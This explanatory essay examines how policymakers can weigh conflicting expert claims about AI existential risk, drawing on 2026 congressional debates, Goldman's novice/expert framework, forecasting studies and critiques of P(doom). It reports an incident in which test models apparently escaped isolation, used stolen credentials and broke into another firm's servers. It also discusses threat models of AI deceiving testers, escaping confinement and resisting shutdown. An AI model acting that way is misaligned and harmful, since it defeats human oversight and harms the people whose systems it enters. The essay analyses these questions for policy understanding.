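# Why policymakers find it hard to judge credibility in disputes over AI existential risk

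## The dispute and the problem it sets a lawmaker

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Others with similar training find the idea far-fetched, and estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Legislators have to decide whom to believe when they choose whether to regulate AI, try to slow it down or leave it alone, and few of them can check the science themselves. The United States Congress faced this difficulty in public over about two weeks in September 2026.

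### Congress in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of gambling with human lives by racing towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

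Current Anthropic employees backed Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that leaders of OpenAI had voiced similar fears days before. Two days later, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*.

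Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, but their proposals had little in common. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) lists a bill from Representative Ted Lieu to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and a plea from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, for prudent policymaking that lets AI flourish. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, wanted a special session.

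The Republican leaders of the House did not take up the cause. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres and spoke of a "partnership" with the AI companies. The Senate was more active. Ted Cruz, who chairs its Commerce Committee, said he was drafting legislation on catastrophic AI risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. OpenAI favoured those talks, but Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups suspected that the talks would end with the industry policing itself.

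The executive branch rejected the warnings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed them to fear of data centres and of change, presented in well-written tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). His department was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk. Over the following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the race to slow down. President Trump answered on Monday 14 September with three posts, quoted at length in Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026). He described "a sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said the only guardrail the technology needs is a strong and smart president.

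More than a dozen Republican lawmakers disagreed with the president and told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said the danger was real and that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading developers had seen. Senator John Kennedy worried that AI could become something like an independent species. Johnson defended the president, saying that the election was 49 days away and that catastrophes tend to appear at such times.

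The House then left for its recess. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already urged lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), and 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). The House had by then passed a bill on data-centre electricity costs, which did not address the larger fear. In late November Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits on AI in the next Congress, and one senator was proposing a select committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

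### What the two sides hold

Those who warn mostly worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. They argue that AI is improving faster than its developers expected and will soon do much of the work of building its own successors, making progress quicker and harder to follow. In their view, nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers has the aims they intended. A system with other aims could hide what it was doing, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and it might have the means to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, discourages anyone from stopping to solve the problem first. Few of them think present systems could do all this, and their warnings are about systems they expect within years. Some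 also worry that people will use powerful AI to make weapons.

Those who offer reassurance give several independent reasons. Some doubt that a catastrophe is likely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but says an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some point out that an AI would need to be much better at long-range planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before it could cause a loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, judged that today's systems cannot cause one. Others think that existing institutions will cope. Michael trusts competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with government to keep the risks down. Trump holds that the government already has ample criminal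 and regulatory power over the companies, and that restrictions would let China take the lead.

Some people who dismiss the warnings still think AI is harmful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI, which are already here. A lawmaker could accept this argument and still not know whether the extinction argument is sound.

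### How little lawmakers can check

Coxon's post gave Congress almost nothing to examine. Forlini complained that Coxon produced no documents, named no project that a regulator could halt and suggested no legislation. VandeHei and Allen called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but in the same article urged members of Congress to take note of them. Lawmakers are therefore being asked to heed warnings that they have little means of checking.

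Legislators also have little time to look further. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also called it "a waste" to have staff learn extensively about AI if a new committee could do the work instead.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is an account by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She judged 80 to 85% of them to be only somewhat familiar with AI, meaning they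 had occasionally used a chatbot for something like drafting a speech. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would step in if the company were building something unacceptably dangerous.

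At her request, one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation.

These figures come from a campaign group describing its own work, and they cover only people who had agreed to meet it. García Martínez wrote to many parliamentarians without an introduction, and those who accepted were probably more curious about AI than those who never replied. If so, familiarity across the whole parliament may have been lower than she found, and one in three is almost certainly too high an estimate of how many of all members would sign after the same meeting. The familiarity figure is also her impression, not a test result. The staffing numbers are easier to trust because they do not depend on anyone's views on AI.

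Her account of how she persuaded people is at least as informative as the number she persuaded. She found that making the extinction claim herself worked badly because she lacked the authority to convince people of it. So she would hand over the 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority and let the parliamentarian read the signatures before she explained further. The signatories included Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. A 45-minute meeting leaves little room for anything else, and a technology firm could use the same method with a different list of names. Several of the people she met said such firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. The fact that a third of her audience took a public stand is therefore some evidence of how lawmakers form views when short of time, but very little evidence of whether the view is correct.

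### The novice/two-expert problem

These lawmakers faced what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/two-expert problem, in which a layperson must choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman's novice either has no opinion on the subject or does not trust that opinion enough to settle the dispute with it. Goldman sets aside the option of studying until one is no longer a novice, because time, cost or ability will usually prevent that before the decision is due. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks exist for people who claim authority based on their knowledge.

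He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, which include formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman does not claim the list is complete. All five are harder to use when the dispute concerns an event that has never happened.

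Judging experts by their arguments is hard for a novice, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Usually the novice cannot tell how well they support the conclusion either. The novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one has an answer to every point and the other never does, that is some sign of superior knowledge, although Goldman warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. In the AI dispute, the crucial premises concern systems that nobody has built. Each side can meet an objection with a further supposition, and often no experiment would force either to stop.

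Goldman shows that another expert's support for a claim counts only if that expert would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. A guru's disciples all believe what the guru believes, so the tenth disciple's agreement adds no evidence to the first's. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at the same company and probably knew the same research and models. Experts can reach a common view of an ordinary event from separate observations, but no one has observed an AI catastrophe, and people on either side may be relying on the same few arguments.

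According to Goldman, credentials work because established authorities vouch that a trainee has mastered a field's basic methods and facts. A university can vouch that someone knows how to train a neural network, but there are no settled methods on which to test someone who forecasts what machines more capable than people would do.

Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Researchers could measure that gap because they had many finished studies of each kind. There are no similar cases to count for a single unprecedented event, so a lawmaker who hears that AI companies issue warnings for commercial reasons still can't tell how much that motive has distorted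 the forecast.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not. A forecast of extinction never becomes checkable in any useful sense. If it comes true, nobody will be left to credit the forecaster. If humanity survives past 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate of somewhat more than 10% either, since the estimate already implied that survival was more likely. The novice has to look at how well the same person forecasts smaller things and hope that the skill carries over.

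Members of Congress used rough versions of these tests in September without naming them. Tillis deferred to people who had seen the technology from inside. Johnson inferred a motive from the timing. Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, thought the case for regulation was straightforward because everyone wanted it, "including the industry". The tests supported different conclusions, and Goldman, who calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", offers no procedure for combining them.

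### Priors and likelihood ratios

Probability theory does supply a way of combining evidence, and Goldman uses it in his analysis of agreement. It needs two quantities. The prior probability is how likely a person thinks a claim is before hearing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With the prior written as odds, the calculation is a single multiplication:

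new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose it rains on one day in five, so the odds of rain are 1:4. A neighbour who follows the forecast takes an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The umbrella is four times as likely to appear on a rainy day as on a dry one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Seeing it multiplies the odds of rain by 4, from 1:4 to 4:4, which raises the chance of rain from 20% to 50%. Another neighbour carries an umbrella every day. That umbrella is equally likely to appear on rainy and dry days, so the ratio is 1 and seeing it leaves the chance of rain at 20%.

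A lawmaker can weigh Hubinger's statement by asking how much more likely someone in his job would be to make it if the danger is real than if it is not. If people in that job would be about as likely to say such things either way, the statement should hardly change the lawmaker's view. The same test applies to experts' reassurances. A defence official's dismissal of the warning should also count for little if the official would have dismissed it whatever the facts were.

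Two people can hear the same warning, trust it equally and still end up far apart because they started with different priors. Suppose two lawmakers both give the warning a likelihood ratio of 4. If the first began at a probability of 10%, she moves to about 31%. If the second began at 0.1%, he moves to about 0.4% and may reasonably feel that little has changed. The anonymous Democrat who thought extreme predictions damage the speaker's credibility was probably reasoning from a similarly low prior, and also treated the prediction as evidence about the person who made it.

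The numbers in the umbrella example come from counting wet and dry days. A lawmaker has no similar count of past AI catastrophes, or of warnings about them that proved right, and so has to estimate both the prior and the ratio by judgement.

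## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

When one expert puts the risk of catastrophe from loss of control over AI at 20% and another puts it at a fraction of 1%, a lawmaker can't tell from those numbers what the two disagree about. Each forecast combines at least four claims, and the experts may agree on most of them.

### Four claims in one forecast

- **Capability:** how capable AI will become, and when.
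- **Goals:** whether such a system would pursue goals harmful to people.
- **Control:** whether people could stop or correct it if it did.
- **Severity:** how bad the outcome would be if they could not.

In public argument, people often fail to distinguish claims about an AI system's capability, its goals, and whether people can control it. Evidence that AI is improving quickly supports a claim about capability but does little to show what goals a more capable system would have. The "kill switch" that Representative Lieu proposed is a control measure, and would help only if the system could not prevent people from using it.

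If a catastrophe requires all four conditions, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose two experts both think there is an 80% chance that AI will far exceed human abilities this century, a 50% chance that such a system would have harmful goals, and a 90% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody could stop it. They disagree only about control. One thinks people would fail to stop it half the time, and the other thinks they would fail one time in 200.

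0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18%

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.18%

They agree on three of the four claims, yet their estimates still differ by a factor of 100. Smaller differences can also add up to a gap of about that size. If one expert's probability is three times the other's on each of the four claims, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 81. This matters to a lawmaker because evidence about shutting systems down might bring the first pair closer together, but no single finding would do that for the second pair.

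Some experts refuse to give numbers, but they can still say which of the four claims they doubt. They should also say whether they are including misuse, because people could cause a catastrophe by using AI as a weapon even if the AI had no harmful goals of its own.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical of AI risk and 11 were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other two sceptics and all 11 concerned participants were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others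 in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would become known, usually by 2030, and would change their estimates for 2100.

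The institute defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently controlled billions of people would not count, although many people who warn about AI would call that an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Two experts who expected the same future could therefore give different estimates of the risk.

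| Median forecast | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | The same, at the end | Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 30% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 40% |

The two groups barely converged, and persuasion does not explain all of the change in their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

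Laziness and misunderstanding do not seem to explain the gap, since everyone put in at least 25 hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it either. The question whose answer was expected to bring the sides closest together was whether outside testers would find, before 2030, that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

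That figure is small partly because the answer to a good crux that would change a person's estimate more is usually the less likely one. The researchers' example of a fairly strong crux is a person who starts at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, which is four times as likely, the estimate rises only to 29.7%.

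Expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. These correspond closely to capability, goals, control and severity. The gap therefore looks more like several differences added together than a single dispute, and lawmakers have little reason to expect one experiment to close it.

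The two groups' forecasts over a thousand years were much closer, but that question allowed more time and covered more kinds of harm: extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The similar answers do not show whether the groups agreed about extinction in the long run, or whether the longer period or the wider definition did more to bring the forecasts together. Even so, the sceptics' answers show that they did not think AI was safe, and many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance. A lawmaker who hears a low estimate should not assume that the expert is advising inaction.

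The two groups based their forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Evidence about current AI systems does little to settle which of these priors is right. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

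Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed strongly cannot show how common either view is. The concerned group was recruited through the funder's own circle, which is another reason not to treat its median as the view of AI experts in general. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The study is better evidence about whether argument can resolve the disagreement. Well-informed people spent weeks on the question, understood each other and hardly changed their forecasts, so an afternoon of testimony seems unlikely to bring two opposing witnesses to agree.

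### When the dispute is about evidence

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which AI researchers and executives talk for hours at a time. A revised version from 2026 covers 491 episodes. Language models broke each guest's case into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their reasoning split. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 7,526 as reaching incompatible conclusions.

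Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how well the models had compared one speaker with another. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the method does not establish who is right. It can still reduce a long conversation to a few points that a lawmaker could ask about.

One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligent system permanently. The models found seven points of conflict, four of which followed from a single disagreement about how AI will develop. LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time to add safeguards at every stage, as engineers did with jet engines. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and he compares a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine.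 The other two basic disagreements are whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether a history of successful countermeasures is any guide to a risk that allows no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and most of their dispute is about control.

Truong and colleagues call all three disagreements researchable. That seems right for the disagreement about the pace of progress, which people can observe as it happens. It is harder to see what research done before a catastrophe would show that humanity could recover from one.

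The comparison between technology investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, is harder to fit under any of the four claims. Andreessen argues that the case for existential risk has no testable hypotheses or predictive models, and that nothing could prove it false. He concludes that it is closer to religious speculation than science and adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Yudkowsky argues that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of confinement or get past security measures.

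If Yudkowsky is right, a reassuring test result becomes less informative as systems improve. A dangerous system that could deceive the testers might be almost as likely to pass as a safe one, so a pass should hardly change anyone's mind. Someone who shares Andreessen's standard would call a theory unscientific if it discounts reassuring results in advance. More test results will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the results would mean.

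Neither position should end the discussion. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof makes sense if the claim is extraordinary, but that depends on the prior, and the concerned group in the 2023 study thought history made the claim fairly ordinary. His complaint about testability is partly right, since resolving the cruxes in that study would have changed people's estimates only slightly, but the concerned participants named observations that would change theirs. Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dismiss because a system might deceive its testers. It would be more useful to a lawmaker if he also said which observations, made before any catastrophe, would show that he was wrong.

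Another of Andreessen's objections is easier for a layperson to examine. He thinks it is contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. The obvious reply is that ability and aims are separate, so a very capable system could be very good at pursuing the wrong thing. A layperson can follow this exchange without technical training, but would need it to judge how likely such a system is.

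The scheme that Truong and colleagues used has no separate category for disagreements over what counts as good evidence, a limitation they acknowledge. Their counts therefore cannot show how much of the wider dispute resembles the one between Andreessen and Yudkowsky.

### Judging experts by how they answer each other

Most of the claims in these exchanges are harder to follow than the one about ability and aims. When a novice cannot assess the arguments directly, Goldman suggests watching how well the experts answer each other. The novice then infers that the expert who argues better probably knows more, and that the one who knows more is probably right.

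A novice can notice that only one side has rebuttals without understanding them. Goldman also thinks quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has already worked through the opposing case, but he considers this a much weaker sign. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people are paid well for a convincing manner, as in adversarial court systems. It is probably a poor guide in legislative hearings too, because companies and campaign groups have good reason to send witnesses who speak well.

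Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, takes this objection much further. He thinks a smooth rebuttal shows familiarity with a subject and skill at arguing, and an industry's paid advocate can have both. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too. His main example is climate change. He thinks the public dispute over it has lasted partly because both sides seem to have good answers.

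Levy makes a similar case against all of Goldman's tests. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert judges a question in someone else's field, and they generally regard the resulting opinions as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge. A person needs to know the field to tell whether a rebuttal is any good or whether money has corrupted a researcher. According to Levy, people instead extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the experts they employ, while someone who trusts a contrarian broadcaster will trust its guests. Both may check credentials and funding conscientiously and end up disagreeing more than before.

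He therefore recommends giving up the search for tests that would help novices decide whom to trust. He would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-supported claims.

Levy argues persuasively that a debate is a poor way to pick a winner. The 2023 study also suggests this, since both groups understood the opposing case and kept their own views. A legislator who waited for one side to run out of answers might wait indefinitely. But Levy's advice to trust well gives little help to a legislator who has to vote when respected scientists are on both sides. Legislators are also among the few people with the power to build the institutions he wants.

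Levy's objection is weaker against a more modest use of the exchange. A lawmaker can ask both experts which of the four claims they dispute, and ask each to state the other's argument in terms the other would accept. The lawmaker doesn't have to settle a technical question to do either. If an expert can't describe the opposing view, the lawmaker has a reason to doubt that expert that doesn't depend on how polished they sound, although an expert who can describe it may still be wrong.

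### One incident with two readings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that each side could take as support for its view. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, reported that the company had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them in a highly isolated environment. But the models reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into another AI company's servers, apparently to get information that would help them complete their task.

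Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, called this a "warning shot" and a reason not to make the models smarter. On this reading, a system pursued its task in a way its makers didn't intend and got past the barrier they had built, and a more capable system could do the same with worse results.

The other reading is that OpenAI built an inadequate barrier around software it had told to attack things. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, compared the missing precautions to seat belts and brakes, which a car should have before anyone drives it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that the word "rogue" attributes human qualities to software and obscures important issues, but it also reported that more researchers were calling for a slowdown. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, made a stronger objection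 about incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents had entered outside databases. Higgins argued that nobody seemed to have forbidden this, so calling the agents rogue excused the company. The argument fits the July incident less well, because OpenAI had at least tried to isolate the models. However, isolating models is different from instructing them to stay inside the environment, and this affects how to interpret what happened.

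The break-in alone is weak evidence for one reading over the other. OpenAI had asked for complex attacks and lowered the safeguards, so a capable model that found a way out might well have broken in under either reading.

| Question | Would favour early loss of control | Would favour an engineering failure |
|---|---|---|
| What limits did the models have? | They had clear instructions to stay inside the test and ignored them | Nobody had told them where the test ended |
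| Did they have reason to think the target was real? | They had strong evidence that it was and went ahead | The test materials indicated that every target was simulated |
| Did they conceal anything? | They removed traces or gave false accounts | They left a complete and accurate record |
| What happened when people intervened? | They worked around attempts to stop them | They stopped at once |
| Does it happen again? | Similar behaviour appears in other models, on ordinary tasks and with normal safeguards | It disappears once engineers repair the barrier |

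Evidence that the AI hid its actions or resisted being stopped would matter most, because a faulty barrier does not explain either. Much of this would be in OpenAI's records, and the company was running its own investigation, so a legislator would have to ask for the evidence or find someone able to inspect it.

The answers could also be mixed. A loss of control may begin with a badly built barrier, and a model may ignore its instructions without having any lasting aim of its own. Even if every fact pointed to an engineering failure, Yampolskiy could reply that engineers will never find every fault before a more capable system does, and LeCun could reply that finding faults in weaker systems is how engineers learn to make stronger ones safe.

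## Reading estimates of the probability of catastrophe

P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure usually records one person's judgement, whereas a weather forecaster can compare today with thousands of earlier days. A lawmaker who hears "10%" may miss this difference and read it like a weather forecast. Two people who quote the same figure may also mean quite different things.

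### What the number leaves out

Some people use "catastrophe" to mean that every human dies. Others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded those futures from its 2023 study. Specialists also blur the two meanings. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls the 25% median of that study's concerned group a probability of "existential catastrophe" in one place and of "extinction" in another.

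The period an estimate covers matters at least as much. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. A 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, comes to about 1.4% a decade, although the two estimates sound similar.

Estimates also depend on conditions that people often leave unstated. Someone who sees an even chance of AI far exceeding human abilities, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, could honestly quote either 20% or 10%. It may also be unclear whether an estimate allows for what governments will do. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) illustrated this with asteroids. If people would almost certainly deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but only because they would act. So a low estimate based on the assumption that governments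 will regulate AI is no argument against regulating it. The reader doubted that anyone could define a "no mitigation" case for AI, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

Finally, the number doesn't show how much its author knows. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about it may both put the chance of heads at 50%.

### The case against using the numbers

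Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to researchers or companies making them. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a probability alone isn't one. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence. They describe three ways a forecaster could answer, and think all three fail for AI.

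People usually justify a probability estimate with past frequencies. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident rate of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The 2023 study gives them some support, since its two groups started from different precedents and reached very different estimates.

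A causal model can sometimes make up for a missing record of past events. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids, and the method doesn't address loss of control. Multiplying probabilities for capability, goals, control and severity still relies on someone's judgement for each of the four inputs, although it looks more like a model.

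That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Among AI experts, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

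A record of accurate forecasts on ordinary questions gives little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. They also suspect that most errors are overestimates, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

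They chose not to examine reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about liberty, but a lawmaker trying to gauge the size of the risk needs to know about errors in both directions.

### The number nobody states

A lawmaker who ignores every estimate still has to vote, and the vote implies something about the probability. Take a measure that would remove part of the risk at a known cost. It is worth adopting, on a simple comparison of costs and benefits, if the probability of catastrophe is above this level:

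break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The measure breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.02%. Anyone who votes against it because the danger is too remote is implicitly treating the probability as lower than that.

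Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving an estimate of their own. They report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought her P(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They also conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Another reader asked how they could be so sure of this if the forecasts are so unreliable, and whether a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

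The reader has a point, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would make things worse is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no better reference class than the forecasts they criticise. But the reply about unstated numbers also proves less than it seems to. A vote shows only whether the lawmaker's estimate is above or below a threshold, and not even that if the lawmaker opposes the measure because it wouldn't work. Having to guess also doesn't make the guess more reliable. The formula has a further weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager: if the assumed loss is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any cost.

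Narayanan and Kapoor's critique seems right that 3% should not be treated as a measurement, but it seems wrong to conclude from it that an unknown probability is negligible. A lawmaker can get some use from poor estimates by first working out how probable catastrophe must be to justify a measure, then checking which estimates exceed that threshold. Both the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% justify the $10 billion measure. A $1 trillion measure with the same effect would have a threshold of 2%, which only the concerned group's estimate exceeds. The dispute over the number therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates is similar.

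### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn agrees that a single probability is a poor way to describe this risk, but he wants lawmakers to ask for more numbers. He distinguishes randomness, like not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, like not knowing what is on the faces. Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to count them, so randomness plays a large part in the uncertainty about them, but ignorance dominates for AI catastrophes. Lohn notes that researchers may find that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time in a test, yet not know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

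In his main example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. You know nothing about the other three.

| Question about the next roll | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much support is there for a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | Only one face definitely has a star |
| What is the probability of a star? | 1/3 | One of the three faces you have seen has a star |
| How much room is left for a star? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two faces definitely have no star |

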